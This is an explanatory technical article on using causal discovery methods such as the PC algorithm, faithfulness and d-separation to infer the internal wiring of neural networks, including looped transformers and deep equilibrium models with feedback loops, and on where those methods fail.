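# Recovering the wiring of neural networks by causal discovery with feedback loops, and where it fails

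## Neural network wiring, causal graphs and the faithfulness assumption

Causal discovery is a set of statistical methods for working out, from observation alone, which variables influence which others. The methods rely on patterns of independence. If two quantities vary together, but the association disappears among cases that share the same value of a third, then the third probably either transmits the influence of one to the other or influences both.

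A trained neural network is a system of variables that influence one another. For each input, it computes many intermediate values, each a function of earlier ones, and a researcher can record them all. Causal discovery could in principle use these recordings to map how the network's parts affect one another. However, the methods rely on assumptions, and the most important one, causal faithfulness, is hard to guarantee.

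### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the values it receives, using weights set by training, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The number a neuron produces on a particular input is its activation.

In a transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, neurons are in multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which alternate with attention heads. For each position in the text, a head compares that position with others and copies over a weighted mix of information from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes heads as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLP blocks as often transforming it or retrieving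 facts.

Heads and MLP blocks do not pass their results to one another directly. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later layers take their input. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) The stream at any depth is therefore the representation of the input plus everything that earlier heads and blocks have added, so any component can in principle act on any component in a later layer. A small transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads has 9,504 possible connections from one head to another, before counting MLP blocks or neurons.

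Neurons are not always the best parts to study, because many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Interpretability researchers have therefore turned to features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one concept. A feature may spread over many neurons, each of which may contribute to many other features.

The usual tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimises

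$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the left-hand term punishes poor reconstruction and the right-hand term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is then the strength of one candidate feature, and only a few are active on any input.

Researchers disagree about whether this detour is necessary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an early contributor to the field, holds as a working hypothesis that the neurons themselves are the interpretable units (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job and only 2–4% cannot yet be explained. He adds that these figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. The word "component" avoids this dispute because it covers any internal part that an analyst chooses to treat as a single variable,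 whether a neuron, a head, an MLP block or a feature.

### What is unknown about the wiring

In one sense, the wiring of a neural network is already known, since anyone with the model file can read every weight and connection. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that we have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but that these facts don't give people any understanding of how the model works.

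Formally, one variable is a direct cause, or parent, of another if there is some setting of all the remaining variables at which changing the first changes the second. In a network with dense weight matrices, nearly every pair of neurons in adjacent layers meets this definition, because almost no weight is exactly zero. The resulting graph is correct, but it has so many edges that it is nearly useless. Researchers want a much sparser graph that shows only the influences among meaningful components that make a difference on the inputs the network actually handles.

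Interpretability researchers call a piece of this sparse graph a circuit if it produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are components of the network and its edges are flows of information. Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP blocks that suffices for a capability, such as comparing two numbers, across a whole dataset. Others trace how features combine to produce the answer to one query. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, also distinguish methods that only observe a network from methods that alter it to see what changes. Causal discovery from recorded activations only observes the network, whereas activation patching overwrites a component's activation in the middle of a computation.

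A complete map of this kind would let people check how a model reaches its outputs instead of trusting the outputs, but it has proved hard to get. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort from its main agenda, understanding networks fully by breaking them into interacting components, to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

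### Causal graphs, by way of a chain and a collider

A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In an intervention, the investigator sets one variable to a chosen value. This replaces the variable's equation with a constant, so its usual causes no longer affect it.

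Suppose that three components form a chain, $A \to B \to C$, with the equations

$$A = N_A, \qquad B = A + N_B, \qquad C = B + N_C,$$

where the noise terms $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ are independent, normally distributed, and have variance 1. $A$ and $C$ are correlated, at about 0.58, because $A$ acts on $C$ through $B$. Now look only at cases where $B$ has some fixed value. What is left of the variation in $C$ comes from $N_C$, which has nothing to do with $A$, so the correlation drops to exactly zero. $A$ and $C$ are dependent, but conditionally independent given $B$.

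In a collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, two arrows meet at the middle variable. Conditioning on this common effect can make independent causes dependent. For example, let $A$ and $C$ be independent with variance 1, and let $B = A + C + N_B$. Among cases with the same value of $B$, the correlation between $A$ and $C$ is −0.5, because if $B$ is high and $A$ is low, then $C$ was probably high.

This difference between chains and colliders makes causal discovery possible, and d-separation extends it to graphs of any size. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. When we condition on a set $S$ of variables, a path is open if every collider on it is in $S$ or has a descendant in $S$, and no other variable along the path is in $S$. $S$ d-separates two variables if no path between them is open. In the chain, $B$ d-separates $A$ from $C$. In the collider, the empty set d-separates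 them, but they are no longer d-separated if we condition on $B$ or any of its descendants.

### From graph to data and back

D-separation is a property of a drawing. Two assumptions connect it with data, and they run in opposite directions.

The Markov condition is the assumption that every d-separation in the graph appears as a conditional independence in the data. For a graph without loops, it holds whenever the noise terms are independent. Park and Raskutti (2016) observe in *Identifiability Assumptions and Algorithm for Directed Graphical Models with Feedback* that a graph with an edge between every pair of variables always satisfies the condition, because it has no d-separations for the data to violate. The Markov condition alone therefore can never justify deleting an edge.

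Causal faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that every conditional independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. It justifies removing edges, because if two components are independent given some set of others, faithfulness implies that no edge joins them. Park and Raskutti define the condition as an equivalence, so their version also includes the Markov condition, but keeping the two separate makes it easier to see which one has failed. They also consider faithfulness a very strong assumption that often does not hold in practice. Several weaker alternatives, called minimality assumptions, favour graphs with fewer edges or more d-separations.

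Even when both assumptions hold, independences do not always determine the direction of an arrow. The reversed chain $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and the fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$, in which $B$ causes both of the others, have the same single separation as the original chain. No test of independence can distinguish these three graphs, although they do not all imply the same effects of intervening on $A$. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the graph without its arrowheads) and the same v-structures (colliders whose two causes have no edge between them).

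For three variables one can count the cases by hand. There are 25 acyclic graphs, and they fall into 11 classes:

| Edges in the skeleton | Acyclic graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

Only the empty graph and the three colliders are the only members of their equivalence classes, so only they can be fully recovered from the data. If all three pairs are joined, independence tests give no information about direction.

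### The PC algorithm

The standard procedure for recovering an equivalence class is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists four requirements: the Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency, and correct decisions from the independence tests. Causal sufficiency means there are no hidden common causes. *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) says more exactly that the outside influences are independent and each acts on only one variable in the model. The basic algorithm also assumes that the true graph has no loops.

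Here is how it runs on data from the collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$.

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each pair without conditioning on anything. $A$ and $B$ are dependent, as are $B$ and $C$, so those edges stay. $A$ and $C$ are independent. Delete their edge, and note that the empty set separated them.
3. Test the surviving edges again, this time conditioning on a neighbouring variable. $A$ and $B$ remain dependent given $C$, and $B$ and $C$ remain dependent given $A$. The skeleton is $A - B - C$.
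4. Look at each trio in which the two outer variables have no edge between them. If the middle variable is missing from the set that separated them, it must be a collider. $B$ is not in the empty set, so the arrows point inwards: $A \to B \leftarrow C$.

On data from the chain, all three pairs are dependent in step 2, so the algorithm removes no edges. In step 3, the test finds $A$ and $C$ independent given $B$, so the algorithm removes their edge and records $B$ as the separating set. Because $B$ is in that set, it cannot be a collider, so step 4 adds no arrowheads. The output is the undirected line $A - B - C$, which represents both chains and the fork.

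With more variables, a further step uses Christopher Meek's rules to orient more edges. If the collider above had a fourth variable $D$ joined only to $B$, the edge would have to run $B \to D$, since the opposite direction would create new colliders that step 4 should have found. The result is a partly directed graph. Its arrows appear in every member of the equivalence class, while each undirected edge points one way in some members and the other way in others.

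Three variables need at most six tests. The number of possible conditioning sets doubles with each additional variable. The algorithm skips most of these sets when the true graph is sparse, but according to the survey of independence tests, it is impractical for dense graphs. This may also be a problem for networks in which each component has thousands of potential inputs.

Statistical errors in a single test can also lead to wrong arrows. Suppose both links in the earlier chain are weakened to a coefficient of 0.2, and there are recordings from 1,000 inputs. The correlations between neighbours are about 0.2, which a standard test will nearly always detect. The correlation between $A$ and $C$ is only about 0.04, and a test at the usual 5% level will miss it about three times in four. When it does, the algorithm deletes the edge between $A$ and $C$ at step 2 and records the empty set. In step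 4 it therefore declares $B$ a collider, which adds a false arrowhead that Meek's rules may carry further.

More data would correct that error, but not a failure of faithfulness. If we add to the original chain, with its coefficients of 1, a direct influence of $A$ on $C$ with a coefficient of −1, then $C = B - A + N_C$. The direct path exactly cancels the path through $B$, leaving $C = N_B + N_C$, which is independent of $A$ even though $A$ acts on $C$ both directly and through $B$. Even with an unlimited sample and every test correct, the algorithm deletes the real edge between $A$ and $C$, reverses the arrow from $B$ to $C$, and returns $A \to B \leftarrow C$.

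Other methods relax some of these requirements. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists several relatives of PC, including conservative variants that declare colliders less readily, and FCI, an extension that allows for hidden common causes. Score-based methods compare how well whole graphs fit the data instead of testing one independence at a time. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that restricting the form of the equations or the noise can distinguish graphs within the same equivalence class. Determining more edge directions this way requires assumptions about how the variables work, and these would need checking for a neural network.

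### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Interpretability researchers use the word faithfulness differently. They call a circuit faithful when it reproduces the behaviour of the full network. To test this, they isolate the circuit, run it on the relevant inputs, and measure how much of the original performance it retains, so circuit faithfulness is a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues use the word in a related sense, for an interpretation that accurately reflects the model's low-level workings, and they show mathematically how an interpretation can be approximately faithful.

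Causal faithfulness relates a graph to a probability distribution, and an analyst usually has to assume it before the search begins. It neither implies circuit faithfulness nor follows from it. In the example with cancelling paths, a circuit that keeps all three components and all three edges reproduces the system perfectly, so its circuit faithfulness is complete, but causal faithfulness fails. A network's activations might also satisfy causal faithfulness while a researcher proposes a circuit that omits half of the important edges and performs badly. A high circuit faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that the PC algorithm would have found the circuit.

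### The question in precise form

Recording the activations of $p$ components on $n$ inputs gives a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. If the inputs are drawn independently from the same source, the rows are a sample from a joint distribution over the components. If a causal graph generated this distribution, which of the graph's edges, directions and loops does the distribution determine, and under which assumptions?

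This is a question about identifiability, which comes before the question of how good a particular algorithm is. If two graphs with different wiring imply the same distribution, no method can tell them apart from recordings alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) urges the field to treat explanations in a similar way, as quantities estimated from traces of a computation, with stated uncertainty and explicit rival hypotheses. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A reasonable-looking graph is therefore weak evidence that the method used to produce it worked.

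Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. The main reason to infer wiring from recordings instead is that it takes fewer runs. A single run yields the activations of every component, while each intervention needs its own run.

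Network recordings also differ from the data for which statisticians designed these methods. A structural causal model has a noise term in every equation, whereas a network in ordinary operation computes each activation exactly from earlier ones, so the variation between rows comes from the inputs. Within a single pass through a transformer, influence between low-level variables runs only from earlier layers to later ones, but this ordering may be lost when the variables are grouped into components. Geiger and colleagues note that merging low-level variables into higher-level ones generally creates cycles, even when the original model has none.

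## Where feedback exists in a neural network and where it does not

Whether an analyst needs causal discovery methods that allow loops depends on the network and on what counts as one variable. A single pass through an ordinary transformer contains no loops. Loops appear when the analyst treats a unit's values at several steps as one variable, or measures a network only after it has settled.

### Residual connections run forwards

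Residual connections in a transformer carry the residual stream forwards, past each layer. They can look like feedback because diagrams show them as lines that branch off before a layer and rejoin the main path after it. Programmers often write the addition of a layer's output to the stream as `x = x + f(x)`, where the x on the left is a new value stored under the old name. This reuse of the name may make x seem to be defined in terms of itself. A structural causal model has a separate variable for each value, with an arrow from the old one to the new one.

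Attention does not create loops either. In models that process text in both directions, positions 3 and 7 can draw on each other, but each uses the value the other had one layer earlier, so both arrows point towards the next layer. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards, but only during training, when it changes the weights. The weights are fixed while a researcher records activations from the finished model.

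The graph of one forward pass is therefore acyclic, and the order of its variables is known. An analyst can rule out every arrow from a later layer to an earlier one before running any tests. This removes the ambiguity between a chain and its reverse, so the analyst only has to determine which edges exist.

### Unrolled, collapsed and equilibrium graphs

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new item. It uses the same units and weights at every step. A causal graph of the network can give each unit a separate node for each step. Arrows then run only from one step to the next, so this unrolled graph is acyclic. Merging each unit's nodes into one produces a collapsed graph, which contains a loop whenever two units influence each other over time. If the network settles into a constant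 state, a third option is to record only that state.

| Graph | One row of data | Columns | Cycle needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | One whole sequence or input | Every unit at every step | No |
| Collapsed | One step of one sequence | Every unit once | Yes, if units influence each other over time |
| Equilibrium | One input, after the network has settled | Every unit once, at its final value | Yes, if the final values depend on each other |

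The collapsed graph is a fair summary of which units influence which, but the time steps, treated as rows of data, are a poor sample. Successive steps of a sequence are not independent draws. The causal arrows also connect different rows, because a unit's value at step 4 acts on other units at step 5. A standard independence test compares only values within the same row.

### Looped transformers

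Looped transformers send the residual stream through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call each execution of a layer a virtual layer, so a model that runs two layers eight times has 16 virtual layers. If every virtual layer has its own nodes, the graph is acyclic. Each row of the data is then one input text, and each column is one component on one loop.

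An equilibrium graph makes sense only if the states stop changing. Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models on school mathematics problems and measured how far each layer's residual stream was from its value on the 128th loop. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama retrofitted with loops settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer of the block had its own fixed point, so the state followed the same path on every loop. The equilibrium graph of such a model is a ring in which the last layer of the block feeds the first.

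Whether a looped model settles seems to depend largely on input injection, which supplies the original input again on every loop. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised 12-layer models and found that all the designs were unstable without it. Most settled with it, but the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps did not.

Training also affects how a looped model behaves when it runs for more loops. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model at a fixed depth of five loops and then ran it for 64. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25%. When they trained it by passing the error signal back through only the last two loops, the rise was at most 2%. They say it is contested whether looped models should have fixed points at all. They also found that tokens in the same text settle after different numbers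 of loops, and not always in reading order, so an equilibrium recording can only be made once the slowest token has settled.

Some looped models have no equilibrium to record. He, Li and colleagues report in *Looping Beyond Twice* that designers typically use two loops in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. One reason is that the variance of the hidden states grows with each loop and the representations drift. With only two loops, the unrolled graph is small anyway.

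Collapsing a looped model's loops into one may not create a cycle, depending on what passes from one loop to the next. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) describes one variant that passes on the residual stream and another that restarts from the input embeddings on each loop. The second variant passes on only the keys and values that attention reads from earlier positions in the text. In this variant, nothing at a given position depends on the previous loop at that same position, so the graph stays acyclic if an analyst merges the loops but keeps the positions separate.

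Leading commercial models may already use looping. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, covered a report that OpenAI was testing "recurrent depth", another name for looping, in connection with its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation graphs of its most advanced models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. If so, their unrolled graphs are of ordinary size, and an analyst could describe a single pass without cycles.

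### Deep equilibrium models

In a deep equilibrium model, the loop is part of the definition. The model has one function $f$, and its internal state for an input $x$ is the state that $f$ leaves unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*, x).$$

The simplest way to find $z^*$ is to start from zero and apply $f$ repeatedly. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) points out that this looks like a feedforward network that receives its input again at every step. If $f$ has $L$ layers, $K$ applications are equivalent to one pass through a network of $K \times L$ layers with shared weights (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026).

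Designers often use faster solvers, such as Anderson's method, which combines several past states to get closer to the answer faster. The intermediate states then depend on the solver as well as on $f$, so a researcher who recorded them would partly be mapping the solver. The natural row for a deep equilibrium model is one input with the settled value of each unit, and the graph needs a cycle wherever settled values depend on each other. A graph with arrows only from the input to each unit would avoid cycles, since $x$ determines $z^*$ when the solution is unique, but it would leave out the wiring between units, which is what the researcher wants to know.

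Some recent designs confine the loop to one part of the network. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's *Solve the Loop* (2026), an ordinary transformer produces an initial output, and a second, usually smaller network refines it until it reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing. Only the second network needs a cyclic graph. During training, the first network's outputs moved so close to the fixed point that removing the solver afterwards did little harm, which shows that a loop in a model's equations can have little effect on its answers.

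Other designs, such as the looped transformer in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026), halt when they reach a fixed point, so they can run more loops on harder puzzles. This makes the unrolled table awkward, because inputs that need more loops fill more columns, while a table of final states has the same columns for every input.

### Generated text as input

When a language model writes an answer, it adds each new token to its input and runs again. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written reasoning of current models to a scratchpad, where a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. In an ordinary transformer, a component in a late layer can affect an early layer at the next position only through the new token. Attention carries information between positions too, but only from lower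 layers to higher ones.

Zhang (2026) proposes a second route for feedback in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*. The decoder's final hidden state at one token becomes part of its input at the next, so influence can return to the early layers without passing through the text.

In both designs, each row of the unrolled table is one complete generation, the columns are the components at each token, and the graph is acyclic. Merging the tokens creates a cycle, but it would usually be wrong to interpret that cycle as an equilibrium, because each step adds a new token, often drawn at random, and generation normally stops without settling into a constant state.

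### A loop of two units

Even when an equilibrium reading is right, the recorded values may not reveal the loop. Suppose that two units each add half of the other's value to a noise term of their own:

$$x_1 = 0.5\,x_2 + e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Solving the two equations together gives

$$x_1 = \tfrac{4}{3}e_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}e_2, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}e_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}e_2.$$

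Each unit has variance 20/9 and their covariance is 16/9, so they correlate at 0.8.

A one-way model can have $x_1$ with variance 20/9 and $x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + u$, where $u$ is independent noise with variance 0.8. The variance of $x_2$ is then again 20/9, and the covariance is again 16/9. Because means and covariances determine a normal distribution, both models produce the same distribution of data. A one-way model with the arrow reversed, from $x_2$ to $x_1$, fits equally well.

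The three models predict different results for an intervention. If we hold $x_1$ at 1, the average of $x_2$ is 0.5 in the loop, 0.8 in the model with an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and 0 in the reversed model. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains that in any two-unit loop, this kind of intervention breaks the return path from $x_2$ to $x_1$. Regression on the undisturbed data gives 0.8 because $e_2$ also affects $x_1$ through the loop, so the predictor is correlated with the noise.

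There are infinitely many other solutions. Let $a$ be the weight from $x_2$ to $x_1$ and $b$ the weight from $x_1$ to $x_2$. With suitable noise variances, any pair that satisfies

$$b = \frac{4 - 5a}{5 - 4a}$$

gives the same covariances. The original loop has $a = b = 0.5$, and the one-way models have one weight of 0.8 and the other of 0. Even $a = b = 2$ works, if both noise terms have variance 4.

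### Conditions for an equilibrium reading

A cyclic set of equations can describe a settled network only if it has exactly one solution for each value of the noise. A linear system with weight matrix $B$ meets this condition when $I - B$ is invertible, which for two units connected by weights $a$ and $b$ means $ab \neq 1$. If both weights are 1, adding the equations gives $e_1 + e_2 = 0$, which random noise almost never satisfies. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, show that cyclic models can also have several solutions with different distributions. For example, $x_1 = \tanh(2x_2)$ and $x_2 = \tanh(2x_1)$ hold when both units are at 0, at about 0.96 or at about −0.96. Where such a network settles depends on its starting state, so the equations alone do not determine the data.

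The network must also reach the solution. A linear network that updates all its units in steps, with the noise held fixed, converges from every starting state exactly when the spectral radius of $B$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. For two units, this means $|ab| < 1$. The loop with weights of 2 has a unique solution, but its activations would grow without limit. Knowing that a network settles rules out that loop, but not the one-way models. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii between 0.45 and 0.52 for the linear part of the update in three language models retrofitted with loops. These values are encouraging, but they leave out the nonlinear part.

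Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, define causal relations at equilibrium by the effects of persistent interventions, assuming that the system settles again. In a looped network, an intervention must therefore overwrite the activation on every pass through the loop. If we overwrite $x_1$ only once in the two-unit example, both units return to their old values, and $x_1$ appears to have no effect on $x_2$.

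A network that settles by itself may not settle again after an intervention. Consider three units:

$$x_1 = x_2 + x_3 + e_1, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + e_2, \qquad x_3 = -x_1 + e_3.$$

From any starting state, this system reaches its unique solution within three steps. But if a researcher holds $x_3$ at a constant $c$, the other two units reinforce each other unchecked. Each changes by $c + e_1 + e_2$ every two steps, so no solution exists unless this sum is zero.

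*Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) excludes such cases by considering only simple models. In a simple model, any subset of the equations has a unique solution for its own variables, given the values of the others. The original two-unit loop is simple, but the three-unit system is not. Simple models also obey a Markov condition based on σ-separation, a version of d-separation that remains valid for them.

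Some deep equilibrium models meet this requirement. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) redesigns the architecture to make $f$ a contraction, a function that brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor, which guarantees a unique fixed point. If distance is measured in the usual way, the guarantee also holds when interventions fix individual units, because two states that agree on those units can differ only in the rest, and $f$ still brings the rest closer together. Such a network is therefore a simple model with its units as variables. A looped transformer that tends to settle has no such guarantee.

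### Recording the steps instead

Suppose a researcher records the two-unit loop at every step, starting from zero and with the noise held fixed:

$$x_1^{(t+1)} = 0.5\,x_2^{(t)} + e_1, \qquad x_2^{(t+1)} = 0.5\,x_1^{(t)} + e_2.$$

The correlation between the units is 0, 0.80, 0.69, 0.80 and 0.78 over the first five steps, and then approaches 0.8. A recording from the first step alone would show no connection.

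We can learn much more about the wiring from two steps than from the equilibrium. After the first step the units equal $e_1$ and $e_2$, so at the second step $x_2^{(2)} = 0.5\,x_1^{(1)} + x_2^{(1)}$ exactly. Regressing the second step on the first recovers the true weight of 0.5, and the order of the steps gives the direction of the arrow. The early steps are the most informative, because the distance from equilibrium shrinks geometrically and later steps become almost identical.

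The unrolled graph must also include $e_1$ and $e_2$, since each affects its unit at every step and would otherwise be a hidden common cause of that unit's values across steps. In a looped transformer with input injection, the injected input is a common cause of this kind, and a researcher can record it.

A recurrent network that reads a new item at every step behaves differently, because the noise changes each time. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* gives the long-run covariance matrix $V$ of such a system through the equation $V = BVB^\top + \Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. For our two units, with fresh independent noise at every step, each variance is 4/3 and the covariance is 0. The units are independent at any one step, even though each drives the other, so the PC algorithm would delete the edge between them. Their influence appears only across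 steps, where $x_1$ at one step has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_2$ at the next. To find it, an analyst would have to put consecutive steps in separate columns of the data, as in the unrolled graph.

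## Reading independences from a graph with loops

An analyst who runs independence tests on a settled network needs to know which independences a graph with loops implies. The d-separation rule identifies them in acyclic graphs, and also in graphs with loops if the equations are linear. In nonlinear systems with loops, it can predict independences that do not exist. A weaker rule, σ-separation, avoids these false predictions but reveals much less about the wiring.

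### Four units with linear equations

Spirtes (2013), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (written in 1995 and put online in 2013), proved that the independences d-separation predicts hold for linear equations with independent noise, with or without loops. He also proved that if d-separation does not predict an independence, some choice of weights and noise in the linear equations violates it.

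Suppose that three units form a loop, $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 1$, and that an outside input, unit 4, feeds unit 2. Every weight is 0.5:

$$x_1 = 0.5x_3 + e_1, \quad x_2 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_4 + e_2, \quad x_3 = 0.5x_2 + e_3, \quad x_4 = e_4,$$

where the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. If $B$ is the matrix of weights, the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

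$$K = (I-B)^\top(I-B) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.25\\ -0.5 & 1.25 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1.25 & 0\\ 0.25 & -0.5 & 0 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The partial correlation of units $i$ and $j$ given all the others is $-K_{ij}/\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$. It is 0 for units 3 and 4, which have no edge between them, but −0.2 for units 1 and 4, which also have no edge between them.

D-separation predicts both results. Conditioning on units 1 and 2 separates 3 from 4, because unit 2 blocks the path $4 \to 2 \to 3$ and unit 1 blocks the path $4 \to 2 \leftarrow 1 \leftarrow 3$. No conditioning set separates 1 from 4, because conditioning on unit 2 or its descendant 3 opens the collider in $4 \to 2 \leftarrow 1$, and otherwise the path $4 \to 2 \to 3 \to 1$ stays open.

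| Conditioning on | Correlation of 1 and 4 | Correlation of 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Unit 2 only | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| The remaining loop unit only | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Both of these | −0.20 | 0 |

Park and Raskutti call units 1 and 4 virtually adjacent, because they have a common child that is also an ancestor of one of them. Such virtual edges occur only in graphs with loops. The PC algorithm would draw an edge between 1 and 4 even with unlimited data and perfect tests.

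In an acyclic graph, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, but this property can also fail when the graph has loops. For example, unit 3 is the only parent of unit 1, and unit 4 is not a descendant of unit 1, but units 1 and 4 still have a correlation of −0.05 given unit 3.

### Why nonlinear loops break d-separation

Two variables are conditionally independent given the rest if their joint density splits into two factors, each of which leaves out one of them. Consider equations of the form $x_j = f_j(x) + e_j$, with independent noise and exactly one solution for each value of the noise. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* gives their density as

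$$p(x) = \lvert\det(I - J(x))\rvert \prod_j p_j\big(x_j - f_j(x)\big),$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the functions $f_j$. Each term in the product involves only one variable and its parents, which causes no difficulty for d-separation. The problem is the determinant. It equals 1 in an acyclic graph and is constant in a linear one (0.875 in the example above), but in a nonlinear loop it can depend on several variables in a way that does not split.

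Spirtes gives a counterexample in which two independent inputs, $X$ and $Y$, control the strength of the links in a loop between $Z$ and $W$:

$$Z = W \times Y + e_Z, \qquad W = Z \times X + e_W.$$

$X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$ and $W$, although d-separation implies that they are independent. They are dependent because the density contains the factor $\lvert 1 - XY\rvert$, which is not a product of a function of $X$ and a function of $Y$. (Spirtes prints the reciprocal of this factor, which leads to the same conclusion.) Gated units in neural networks also multiply signals, so d-separation could fail in the same way for a loop through them.

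Ordinary activation functions can have the same effect. Let four units form a ring, $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 1$, in which each unit computes $\tanh(w x)$ from the previous unit's value $x$ and then adds noise. D-separation predicts that units 1 and 3 are independent given 2 and 4. The determinant is

$$1 - w^4 s_1 s_2 s_3 s_4,$$

where $s_i$ is the slope of the tanh function at $w x_i$. Since $s_1$ varies with $x_1$ and $s_3$ with $x_3$, the density does not split and the prediction is false.

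The size of the error depends on the weights. If $w = 0.5$, the determinant stays between 0.94 and 1, so the dependence is slight and a test would need a very large sample to detect it. If $w = 0.95$, the determinant ranges from 0.19 to 1. D-separation may therefore be a good approximation for weak loops.

Forré and Mooij (2017), in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, construct another ring of four variables in which d-separation fails. The joint density is positive almost everywhere and the variables determine every noise term, so the failure does not come from a degenerate distribution. They also give conditions, which they call quite restrictive, under which d-separation still holds in a nonlinear loop. Roughly, the noise must be recoverable and a determinant must factorize along the graph.

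### Discrete variables

Pearl and Dechter argued in 1996 that d-separation remains valid for nonlinear loops if all the variables are discrete (*Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, Pearl 2013). Their argument assumed that the noise determines a unique solution. Neal showed in 2000 that this assumption is too weak (*On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, Neal 2011).

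Neal's counterexample has seven binary variables. An upstream loop, taken alone, has two possible states, and a downstream loop has no solution for one of them. Ruling out that state gives the whole system a unique solution, but it also means that information flows against the arrows. In every solution, the upstream variable $X_2$ is 0 if two independent coin flips, $X_4$ and $X_5$, agree and 1 if they differ. The flips are therefore dependent given $X_2$, although $X_2$ d-separates them.

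Neal reports Pearl's suggested remedy, which is to require that some scheme for updating each variable from its parents reaches the unique solution from any starting state. Forré and Mooij instead require a unique solution for every part of the graph that contains all of its own causes. Neal's upstream loop does not meet this condition.

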